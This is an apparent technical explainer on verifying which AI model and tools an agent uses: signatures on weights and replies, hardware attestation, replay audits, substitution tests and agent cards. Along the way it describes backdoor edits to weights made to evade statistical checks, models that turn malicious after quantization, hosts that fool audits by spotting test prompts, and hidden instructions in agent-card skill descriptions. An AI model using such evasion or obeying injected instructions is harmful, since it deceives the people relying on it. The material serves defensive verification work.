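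### Signing a compressed copy

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy instead of the files that the provider signed. A quantized copy stores each weight in fewer bits (often about 4 instead of 16) so that the model fits in less memory. Quantization, like fine-tuning, changes the file's hash, so the provider's signature doesn't match the copy. A third party often makes the copy and can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it, and a dishonest party could sign a copy that contains a backdoor.

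*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that ties a quantized copy of a model to the original. The record contains the hashes of both, the hash of the quantization program, and the size of the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer might be a sign of tampering.

A stronger check would be to repeat the quantization and see whether the hashes match. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether this is possible for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded enough about the software and machine to repeat the quantization from that record alone, although the original weights and calibration data seemed to be available for up to 148.

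Model files can be reproducible even when their published records are incomplete. Liu and Tsai took eight files from four repositories whose publisher had documented more than most. They could reproduce one exactly from the published information, and seven after adding two missing details. One was the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the computer multiplies and adds in one step or two, which slightly changes the rounding. With one-step arithmetic switched off, both types of computer they tested produced identical files in all four formats. The model's error in predicting text rose by 0.06%, within the margin of error.

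An exact match matters because a very small edit can change what a model does. Liu and Tsai altered the weights for a single word by so little that none of their statistical tests could distinguish the edit from ordinary rounding differences. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Limits on rounding error, like those in Sharif's record, could miss this kind of edit. A hash comparison would catch it if unedited copies are always identical.

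Even an exact match doesn't rule out a malicious original. Someone can prepare a model so that it behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. Sharif cites research in which this kind of attack succeeded 88.7% of the time. The quantization itself would be done correctly, so anyone who repeated it would get the same harmful file.

### From the training data to a signed reply

Sharif's quantization record is one link in a longer chain. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

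| Record | What the signer hashes | What else the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every document, with the hashes combined into one | Claims about licences and screening for malicious documents |
| Weights | The whole model, or each layer separately | The hash of the training-data record |
| Quantized copy, if any | The original, the copy and the quantization program | Rounding errors and the hash of the weights record |
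| Deployment | The weights that the host loads | The host's public key, evidence from the hardware, and the hash of the previous record |
| Reply | The prompt and the reply | The model's name, its weights hash, the deployment's identifier, the time and a one-time number |

L would keep a root key in secure hardware for years and use it to sign keys that last for months. L would use those keys to sign the weights and deployment records. The host would sign replies with another key, replaced at least monthly. If C hosts the model, C proves that it has L's authorisation by presenting a deployment record in which L has signed C's public key.

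When E's agent receives a reply from C, it finds the signature in the headers, the lines of technical information that accompany a web message. It looks up the public key on L's website, reassembles the data that C signed and checks the signature. It also checks that the reply is no more than about five minutes old and that the one-time number is new. An auditor could follow the records back to the training data. The draft still needs work, because the signed data includes the model's version and the deployment's identifier, which aren't in the headers that Sharif defines, so the agent would have to get them some other way.

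C could also register L's model, receive a deployment record, and then answer with a cheaper model while signing with the same key. Every signature would still be valid, so the deployment record has room for evidence from the hardware about what the machine is running. Another individual draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), builds its receipts on such evidence.

The scheme in *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) needs no special hardware. The operator signs a document naming the model, the hash of its weights and its quantization, and every receipt refers back to that document. Rotzin reports that the system was handling live traffic in June 2026 and that signing took 0.785 milliseconds per piece of output. The draft overstates its protection when it lists model substitution among the threats it covers, because the receipts depend on the key of the operator, who could substitute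 the model.

### A seal on each reply

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), another individual draft without IETF endorsement, concentrates on the reply and leaves out the training data and the weights hash. It borrows from email, where a receiving server can check a message's signature, the list of servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and the domain's policy on messages that fail these checks.

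Suppose C serves L's original model under L's name. L has an entry in a Serving Register, a list that its operator signs. The entry contains L's public keys, the names of L's models, and the web addresses that may serve them. L also publishes a record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. The record points to the entry and includes a hash of L's keys. If a dishonest register operator replaced L's keys with its own, the hash would no longer match.

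E's agent sends C a prompt with a random identifier. C attaches a seal to its reply. The seal is a signature over the exact reply, the model's name, L's name, the identifier, the hash of the prompt and the time. The agent chooses the identifier so that it can recognise a recorded reply that someone has sent again. If the reply arrives in pieces, C sends one seal before the text and another after it, so the agent can reject the wrong provider before using any of the text.

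The agent then makes these checks:

1. It finds L's entry through its own settings or L's domain, never through the seal.
2. It confirms that the register has not revoked the entry.
3. It checks whether L has promised to seal every reply. If so, a missing seal counts as a failure.
4. It checks the identifier and the time, usually allowing five minutes.
5. It verifies the signature with a key from L's entry.
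6. It confirms that the entry includes the provider and model named in the seal.
7. It compares the address it contacted with the authorised addresses.
8. It compares the hash of the prompt with the prompt it sent.

Without the first check, the seal could determine which entry is used, so a different registered provider could answer, seal its own reply correctly and pass every signature check. The last check only produces a warning, because a company may have good reasons to add instructions to a prompt before it reaches the model.

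The seventh check is also weaker than it looks, because if the seal is valid but the address is not on L's list, the agent still accepts the reply as "relayed". Flores allows this because of routers, companies that pass prompts on to various models. Suppose a customer pays a router for model X and the router uses the cheaper model Y. The router can pass on Y's real seal, which names Y, or remove it, which the customer will notice if the provider has promised to seal everything. It can't forge a seal for X because it doesn't have the key. If customers rejected all relayed replies, even an honest router couldn't use a seal to show which model it used. So in practice, C proves its authority mainly by holding a key from L's entry.

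None of this stops C from sealing Y's reply as X's. Flores acknowledges that a seal is not evidence that the named model did the computation. The seal also identifies the model by name, not by a hash of its weights. If L uses one name for several versions of a model, a valid seal shows only that C claims to have used one of them. Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights.

Agents raise two further problems. First, agents do much of their work through tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as "pay $320". The two formats Flores defines for replies sent piece by piece cover ordinary text but not tool calls. Second, the seal goes to the agent, not to the hotel. E could forward it, but the hotel would learn only that C had once sealed this text, not that the text was related to the booking.

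So far the system exists mainly as test software. Flores has published a program that performs most of the checks and a mock provider to test it against, but knows of no real provider that signs its replies. No production register is operating either.

### Signing the agent's web requests

Signatures on web requests are much further along. RFC 9421 (HTTP Message Signatures), a published IETF standard, defines how to sign parts of a web message. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies it to bots and agents. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted this draft in September 2026, so it has more standing than Sharif's or Flores's, but it is not yet a standard.

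In the travel example, E publishes its public keys at an address on its website. When E's agent contacts the hotel, it includes that address and signs it together with the hotel's domain, the time and an expiry time. The hotel fetches the keys and checks the signature. It can then recognise E's agent on later visits, even if E changes its keys, because the address stays the same.

The hotel learns that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that this "says nothing about who operates the Agent". In practice the domain often points to the operator, but the hotel would have to confirm that separately, for example with GLEIF's registered identities. If a platform signed for all its customers with one key, the domain would point to the platform.

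The signature contains nothing about the model, so E could replace L's model with a competitor's and the hotel would see no difference. The minimum signature doesn't cover much of the request either. Anyone who intercepts it can use it for any page or action on the hotel's site until it expires, which the draft recommends should take no more than 24 hours. The body of the request, which would usually contain the dates and price, is unsigned unless the agent adds a hash of it. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

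The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 agents that signed its requests. More agents do so now. According to the *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a website-analysis software company, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT Agent and Operator, and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Browser signs by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, verify the signatures. Google signs some requests from its own agent, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

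### Fine-tuning, prompts and stolen keys

Because L's signature doesn't cover B's fine-tuned model, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests that B attach a new signature that refers to L's. The hotel could then trace B's model to L.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, can turn a travel agent into a scam caller without changing the model's weights, so the weights signature remains valid. Sharif's deployment record has no field for the system prompt. If E includes the system prompt in each request to C, the hash of the request covers it but doesn't reveal what it says. If C adds instructions after receiving the request, neither Sharif's signature nor Flores's seal would show it.

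Anyone who steals a key can sign whatever they like. In Sharif's design, a thief with L's root key could forge the entire chain, from the training data to the replies. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. E can only remove a stolen key from the list on its website, and the hotel may keep accepting that key until it refreshes its copy of the list.

Flores distinguishes between retired and compromised keys. Seals made before a key's retirement remain valid. If the provider reports a key as compromised, every seal made with it becomes invalid, whatever its date, because a thief could have backdated it. This protects customers from forgeries, but a provider could also disown an embarrassing sealed reply by claiming that its key was stolen. Flores advises customers to save the result of their check with a copy of that day's register, and suggests a permanent public log of the register as future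 work.

### Why a provider might stay silent

Computing costs are unlikely to hold providers back. Flores's seal requires one extra signature at the end of a reply and no delay while the model is writing. The commercial risks are greater. If C serves a cheaper model without a signature, it can blame a mistake or a misunderstanding, but if it signs the wrong model's name, the customer has lasting evidence of a false statement. Honest providers also face a risk, because a weights hash on every reply would show customers each time the provider switched to a more heavily quantized version to save money.

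Signing also makes it harder for a router substituting a cheaper model, or someone serving stolen weights, to impersonate a provider whose customers expect its signature. The Coalition for Secure AI expects trusted producers to gain market share, especially in regulated industries, where customers could set their systems to load only models with approved signatures. A signature could just as easily help a claimant prove who released a faulty model, so the coalition overstates the benefits when it claims that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence.

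More providers might sign replies if they gained something by it, as agent operators do with Web Bot Auth. Websites already block or slow down bots they don't recognise, so an operator can gain access by signing its agent's requests, and companies started doing so before the IETF group had adopted a draft. Model replies have no comparable gatekeeper. The nearest equivalent is a large customer such as E, which pays C and could make signed replies a condition of the contract. E's software could begin by reporting unsigned replies without rejecting them, which Flores's design allows. The hotel has no contract with C or L, so it would have to ask E for the evidence.

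## Checking which model an agent runs

C hosts the model behind E's travel agent, and signatures can't stop C from answering with a cheaper model. Catching such model substitution requires checking the computation or its results, and how well that works depends mostly on the checker's access. E could learn almost exactly what C's processors run if it had evidence from them, but it has to rely on statistics if it sees only the text of the replies.

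| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker must trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A signed report from the host's processor | The chip's manufacturer | Slightly slower replies | Stolen chip keys |
| Proof of computation | A mathematical proof from the host | The cryptography | Seconds to minutes per proof, even for small models | Too slow for large models |
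| Notarised transcript | A record of the agent's exchange with the model's API | A notary and the API | Replies up to eight times slower | The API may run another model |
| Replay | Recorded inputs and access to the same model | The records and whoever reruns the model | One extra run per check | Models that rarely repeat themselves |
| Marked summaries | A secret key, set up with the provider's help | The auditor who holds the key | Extra training for each model | The answer may come from another model |
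| Text-only tests | Replies, and a reference copy of the model | The reference copy | Tens to hundreds of requests | Similar models and small shares of substitution |

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor can also sign a report of what the enclave is running. If C hosted B's model in an enclave, E could check it as follows:

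1. C loads its serving software into the enclave, and that software loads B's weights. The processor hashes the software, and the software hashes the weights. Together these hashes are the "measurement".
2. The enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. E sends a random number. The processor signs the number, the measurement and the enclave's public key, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
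4. E checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hashes it expects.
5. The enclave signs each reply with its own key.

Without the fifth step, C could attest one honest machine and send most of E's requests to another.

The protection slows the model only a little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy host works, the protected chip produced 943 tokens (pieces of words) per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%.

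E no longer has to trust C, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. Anyone with such a key could sign a false measurement for any machine. E also needs to know which hashes to expect. B's signature on its weights supplies the hash for the weights, but the hash for the serving software is harder to get, because hosts update that software often and may keep it private. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software. They see adoption as the main barrier, since C has to install suitable chips and agree to offer the reports.

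### Proofs of computation

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. C first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, C's software turns the model's calculation into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold for the committed weights, the prompt and the reply. E can verify the proof quickly without running the model.

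Producing the proof is the hard part. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters. In late 2025 they judged that such systems could handle language models only up to about the size of GPT-2, from 2019. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives a figure that is far more favourable for the model's size, about 120 seconds per proof for 7 billion parameters. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because that model is more than 100,000 times larger than LeNet-5. Zhou took the 120-second figure from the published description of another system, BAID, without rerunning that system. At either speed, proving every call would take too long for a travel agent that calls its model 20 times per booking.

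### Proving that the deployer did not forge the output

The hotel may have more reason to doubt E than C, because E runs the agent's software and could replace the agent's output. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

Their framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), starts with an Agent Identity Document. It lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each of them, and its hash serves as the agent's identifier. For a model that the agent reaches over the internet, they recommend a Web Proof, which brings a third party called a notary into the encrypted connection. On an ordinary connection, E holds the whole session key and could write a convincing fake transcript afterwards. A Web Proof prevents this by splitting the key:

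1. E's server and the notary open the connection to C's API together. Each holds part of the session key, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. E's server sends the prompt and receives the reply. The notary cannot read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. E shows the hotel the relevant parts of the transcript and hides the rest, such as its API key.
5. The hotel checks those parts against the notary's signature and the identity document.

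Unlike Flores's seal, a Web Proof requires no change from C, but it adds delay. In tests with real APIs, a first message to GPT-4o took 3.3 seconds instead of 2.2. Each later request resends the conversation, so the 32nd message took 7.3 seconds. For the fastest model in the test, the 32nd message took almost eight times as long as a direct call. Sending requests through a proxy inside an enclave is faster, adding at most about 20% to the time, but it exposes everything to the enclave in plain text.

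Grigor and colleagues combined an enclave proxy with Web Proofs in a trading agent called VeriTrade. It fetches public market prices through the proxy and uses Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which carry a secret API key. A verifiable trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average.

VET assumes that C runs the model it claims to run. The hotel would learn that a text came from C's server, but not which model produced it, so the hotel would need an enclave at C as well. Even with a genuine agent, E could ask the same question ten times and present only the answer it prefers. E could also reuse an old proof, because the system doesn't yet check that proofs are fresh. The notary must be honest too, though several organisations could share the role.

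### Running the model again

If C's API offers no such evidence, E or an auditor can take a recorded input, run the declared model on it again and compare the results. Zhou's version of this replay test works as follows:

1. When the agent acts, it records the model version, the settings, the random seed and hashes of the input and output. The sender of the input signs the record as well, so the agent can't later invent an input that would explain its output.
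2. The auditor asks for the original texts and checks them against the hashes.
3. The auditor runs the declared model on the same input with the same settings.
4. If the agent has promised exact repetition, the two outputs must be identical. Otherwise their similarity must reach a set threshold.

Each check takes about as much computation as the original run, and the auditor sees the prompt. Zhou also built a proof that two outputs are similar enough, without revealing either text. It takes 0.17 seconds to produce for about 1,000 characters. But the proof doesn't show that the second output came from the declared model, so someone still has to trust whoever did the rerun.

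The method depends on models giving the same output each time they get the same prompt, and many don't. Even when a host sets the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero, rounding differences can change a word, which may then change every word after it. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open models, no output exactly matched the one they generated locally.

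Zhou measured this at temperature zero for nine models from seven providers, all now somewhat old. The score was the share of character positions at which two outputs agreed. Repeated outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, those from GPT-4.1 0.617, and those from Kimi K2.5 0.169. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence of substitution if the agent is supposed to run Haiku, but weak evidence if it is supposed to run Kimi, because Kimi's own outputs differ almost as much as those from different models. The score exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one extra word near the start shifts every character after it. On a measure of shared words, outputs from the same model averaged 0.710 and those from different models 0.321.

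Choosing a threshold is difficult. The best threshold for the character score was 0.146, where the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions added up to about 43 percentage points. For prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10. The average score for different models is 0.114, so an average substitute would pass, although Zhou describes that average as well below the threshold.

Replay did much better against three open models that Zhou had deliberately altered by training hidden backdoors into them. It detected the altered versions at least 90% of the time in all 357 test configurations, usually with as few as ten checks. The training had also changed the models' ordinary replies, which made the altered versions easy to detect. Zhou leaves open whether replay would catch stealthier alterations. Liu and Tsai's edit to the weights for a single word suggests that some could be much harder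 to find.

### How much a run of passed checks proves

Zhou derives a limit on how often an agent could still be running something else after an auditor replays *n* of its runs and all of them pass.

Let *p* be the share of all runs that would fail a replay check. A run chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor then picks a small number α, the risk of error they will accept. If (1 − *p*)^*n* is less than α, a perfect record would have been very unlikely, so the auditor rejects that value of *p*. The largest value that remains is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = α. Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives the bound:

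ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With α = 0.05 and *n* = 59, α^(1/*n*) is about 0.9505, so ε is just under 5%.

| Passed checks | Largest share of divergent runs, α = 0.05 | Largest share, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

For small shares, ε is roughly 3/*n* when α = 0.05, so halving the remaining doubt takes twice as many checks.

The bound holds only if the auditor picks the checks at random from the agent's real runs and the host can't predict which ones. A host that recognises test prompts can pass any number of checks by running the right model for those prompts, then use a cheaper model for everything else. E's auditor should therefore let the agent finish its work, have it commit to the records, and only then choose which runs to replay.

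Even with random checks, 299 passes are consistent with about 100 divergent bookings out of 10,000. An attacker who interferes with one booking in 1,000 would have about a 74% chance of escaping all 299 checks. A reply also counts as divergent only if its text falls below the similarity threshold, so one that differs from the genuine reply only in the payment account could pass.

An honest host can also fail. If reruns of the declared model fall below the threshold 5% of the time, the host has only about a 5% chance of passing 59 checks in a row. The auditor could allow some failures, but would then need a different bound.

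### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Replay becomes less useful when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a search agent finds a hotel and a booking agent reserves it. The booking agent's model reliably gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can replay the search agent. An auditor can confirm that the booking agent responded correctly to the search result, but not that the search agent's declared model produced that result. A substituted model could have chosen the hotel, and this uncertainty carries over to any agent that relies on the booking.

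Zhou states this as a theorem. If agent *k* is the first unverifiable agent in a chain, nobody can trace any later agent's output back to the person who started the chain, even if every later agent passes its own replay. A missing record has the same effect, because the auditor has no reliable input to replay. The later outputs may still be correct, and the auditor can still verify everything before agent *k*.

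Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end, where nothing else depends on them. If an unrepeatable model has to go in the middle, a person could review its output, or its host could run it in an enclave.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some providers show a short summary of a model's reasoning alongside its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes hiding a mark in these summaries. An auditor later needs only the returned text to check for the mark, but the provider has to cooperate beforehand.

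The auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of words, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The provider switches on the add-on for summaries but never sees the word list. To test a summary, the auditor counts how many of its words are in the claimed model's set and compares the count with what that model normally produces.

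Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this on four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, replacing half of the replies with another model's. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, they caught 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and all on code. Deleting or reordering words barely affected detection, but translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average detection rate to 79%. In the worst case, a provider that trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries got 63% of its forgeries accepted.

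The larger weakness is that only the summary carries the mark. C could use the right model for a short summary and a cheaper one for the answer, which is the part E pays for. The method therefore works better for a provider that wants to show that it is honest than for one that E suspects of cheating.

### Tests on returned text alone

An ordinary customer usually has only the replies. Cai and colleagues described the customer's problem as a statistical test. For a prompt *x*, the claimed model gives each possible reply *y* with some probability P_claimed(*y*|*x*). The customer wants to know whether the replies that arrive follow the same probabilities. A dishonest host can make this harder by substituting only some of the replies. If it does so for a share ρ, the customer receives a mixture:

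P_served = (1 − ρ) × P_claimed + ρ × P_substitute

With ρ = 0.1, nine replies in ten are genuine, and the host still saves money on the tenth.

In 2025 Cai and colleagues found that the text-only methods of the time were poor at detecting substituted models. Text classifiers distinguished a model from its quantized copy no better than chance. Asking a model for its name failed when the host had instructed it to give a different one. A statistical comparison of two sets of replies could detect some full substitutions, but when a quantized copy wrote only 20% of the replies, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. The token probabilities that some APIs return gave stronger evidence, but a host can stop providing them.

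Honest hosts don't all run a model in the same way. One might raise the temperature, another might discourage repeated words, and a third might add its own system prompt. All of these change the text the model produces, so an auditor who compares every host with one reference set-up may wrongly accuse honest hosts of running a different model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test in October that allows for this. It relies on the fact that an honest change of settings usually makes all the replies slightly unusual, whereas a substitute makes a few replies very unusual. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and proceeds as follows:

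1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect one reply to each.
2. Run the claimed model over each reply and record how surprising it finds every token. The surprise *s* is the negative logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Subtract the surprise *H* that the model would expect at that point, add up the differences, and divide by their expected spread: *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ², where σ² is the variance of the surprise at each token.
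4. Find the one temperature at which the *z* scores of all 200 replies add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
5. Count the replies whose *z* is still above 3. Raise an alarm if there are more than the auditor's own copy of the model produces under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the limit was five very unusual replies. If a host used another model for 10% of 200 replies, about 20 would come from that model, and six very unusual replies would be enough to raise an alarm.

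Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it that they classed as honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every host. When they then replaced 10% of replies with replies from other models, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

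The test was worst at detecting substitution with the claimed model's previous release, its closest relative. On short replies, it detected 10% substitution only 33% of the time. When the previous release came from the developer's own platform and the replies were long, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even at 25% substitution.

The test produces false alarms again when a host uses a setting outside the auditor's list. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition penalties from their list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of short-reply audits. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of short-reply audits and 99% of long-reply audits, even with the full list.

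IRIS may be more practical for a closed model, whose weights the auditor can't get, because it needs only a trusted source of the claimed model's replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) introduced the method. The auditor asks language models for random digits or coin flips and trains a classifier to recognise the characteristic biases in each model's answers. The auditor also calculates in advance how many requests the audit will need.

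IRIS can estimate the share of substituted replies as well. Suppose 2% of the genuine model's replies look suspicious to the classifier, compared with 62% of the substitute's. If 20% of the host's replies look suspicious, the estimated share is:

ρ = (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.30

If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, the 62% is unknown. Replacing it with the maximum, 100%, gives a lower limit of about 18%.

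Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated dishonest hosts by mixing real replies from 17 models. When 30% of replies came from a substitute model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time using 80 requests, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. Its estimates of the substituted share were typically within about four percentage points. These results cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. In a more lenient test, detecting 40% substitution took about 8 requests and detecting 5% took about 64. For models that differ only slightly, halving the substituted share roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

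A dishonest host can also recognise a request for random digits more easily than an ordinary prompt, so it could send that request to the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite other work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

In a live test, they compared hosts of the same open model and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level software that runs the model. Whether such differences count as cheating depends on what the host promised. Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantization as substitution, while Mei and colleagues count some quantized versions as honest configurations. E could avoid this dispute by writing the precision it expects into its contract with C.

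### How often resellers substitute models

Many customers reach a model through a reseller. Zhang, Zhang and Qin summarise two studies from 2026. The first examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. About 45.8% of the services failed a fingerprint check, and a model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The second study found resellers that downgraded or switched models without telling customers, or billed incorrectly.

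A failed fingerprint check doesn't prove fraud, because an unusual system prompt or a quantized copy can also cause one. The 45.8% figure may therefore overstate how much cheating there is. Those services are also unlikely to be typical of companies like C that sell under their own names. A small model sold as GPT-5 is harder to explain as a difference in settings. If C were buying its replies from such a reseller, E's customers could be relying on a model that neither E nor the hotel had heard of.

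## Capability manifests

A capability manifest is a machine-readable list of an agent's tools, permissions and limits. A relying party has reason to ask for one because it can know who deployed an agent and which model it runs without knowing what the agent can do. For example, a hotel's booking agent that can only search and book can at worst make bad bookings, but the same model with an email tool could also send a guest's passport number to a stranger.

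Such a list can go out of date within minutes. Many agents pick up new tools while they run, from plugin marketplaces or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. This gradual change is called capability drift. Zhou is most concerned about agents that gain a tool while all their credentials stay valid. A certificate that ties a key to a company contains nothing about tools. A token in the proposed OIDC-A format can describe an agent's capabilities, but only as they stood when the server issued it. Hashing the agent's program doesn't reveal the new tool either, because a program that loads its tools from elsewhere stays the same when it loads another.

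Zhou blames a confusion between tools and conversation. A language model receives both tool descriptions and customer messages as text, but they differ greatly for the software around it, because the tools determine which actions are possible and the conversation influences which of them the agent takes. On this view, a new tool should need fresh approval, while a new message should only need to be recorded.

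### The Agent2Agent card

Companies already publish one kind of agent description, the agent card, which is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets one company's agent give work to another's. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The software company Atlassian, for example, serves a card for its Rovo agent at a public address documented in its *Agent Card schema*.

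Suppose E's booking agent is trying to hire the search agent of another company, G. It would first read G's card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which are shown below.

| Field | Required? | What it contains | Example for G's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description, version | Yes | Text for people and other agents to read | "Room Finder", version 2.1.0 |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Web addresses in order of preference, each with its protocol | g-search.example/a2a |
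| Provider | No | The organisation's name and website | G |
| Capabilities | Yes | Optional protocol features, such as sending results piece by piece | Sends results piece by piece |
| Skills | Yes | For each skill, an identifier, name, description and tags, with optional example requests | "Find a room", tagged "hotel" |
| Input and output modes | Yes | The formats the agent accepts and returns | Text |
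| Security schemes and requirements | No | How a caller must log in | OAuth |
| Signatures | No | One or more signatures over the card | G's signature |
| Documentation and icon | No | Links | A help page |

The "capabilities" field has a misleading name, because it covers features of the protocol rather than what the agent can do in the world. The skills come closer to describing that, but Google Cloud calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". The card has no standard field for the agent's tools, model or permissions. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that this is deliberate. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller doesn't see its tools, memory or plans. G's card could list only "Find a room" even if the agent behind it also had access to email.

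A card is therefore more like an advertisement than a manifest. Cards also describe only agents that accept work. G's agent needs a card so that others can hire it, but E's agent can contact the hotel without one.

### What a signature on a card proves

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a provider can sign its card after removing the signatures field and certain default values and putting the rest into a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces. The reader prepares the card the same way and checks the signature with the provider's public key. Without the standard form, two programs could write the same card differently and get different hashes.

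A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the keyholder signed it. This helps against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the web address, so that work goes to the attacker's server. But the attacker could replace the signature with their own. A signature may include a link to the signer's public keys, and if the reader's software trusts whatever key it finds there, the attacker's signature will pass. E's software therefore needs an independent way to confirm which key belongs to G. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare similarly distinguishes checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

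Even with G's real signature, the card contains only G's own claims. G can sign a card that lists skills its agent lacks or omits skills it has. A malicious author can also hide instructions in a skill's description, which then enter the prompt of the hiring agent's model. Red Hat treats checking the claimed skills as a separate project.

The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but it leaves signing optional. Signing is also optional in AG2, a framework for building agents. According to its documentation, *Card Signing*, developers must switch on signing and verification separately.

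### A certificate tied to the tool list

Zhou's capability-bound certificate is an attempt at a manifest that stops working when it stops being true. It extends the certificate format that websites use, and so far it exists as a prototype with open-source code. E's booking agent might have a certificate like this:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's identifier and public key, and who certified it | Booking agent, certified by E |
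| Model | Provider, name and version | B's travel model, version 3 |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions | hotel_search and hotel_book |
| Limits | The most sensitive logins it may use, levels of sub-agents, permitted models, and request rate | Two levels, 60 requests a minute |
| Repeatability | Whether the same input should give the same output, for replay checks | Similar but not identical |
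| Validity | Start and end dates | 1 to 31 December |
| Signature | The issuer's signature | E's signature |

The issuer puts the tools into a standard order and format and hashes the whole list:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical{(name, version, code hash, permissions) for every tool})

Later, the same calculation on the agent's current tools gives H_now. The agent gets access only if H_now = H_cert. The calculation excludes the agent's memories, its conversations and a customer's preferences, so the agent can learn that F dislikes ground-floor rooms without a new certificate. The certificate also has no field for the agent's standing instructions, so E could rewrite them without changing the hash.

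The check takes place when the agent asks to use something protected, such as the login for E's payment account. The verifier goes through four phases and refuses access if any of them fails:

1. **Chain.** It confirms that the chain of certificates starts from a root it trusts, checks each signature, and checks that no agent has wider limits than whoever certified it.
2. **Tools.** It hashes the current tool list and compares the result with the certified hash.
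3. **Limits.** It checks that the login is not too sensitive for this agent.
4. **Revocation.** It checks that nobody has revoked the agent's certificate.

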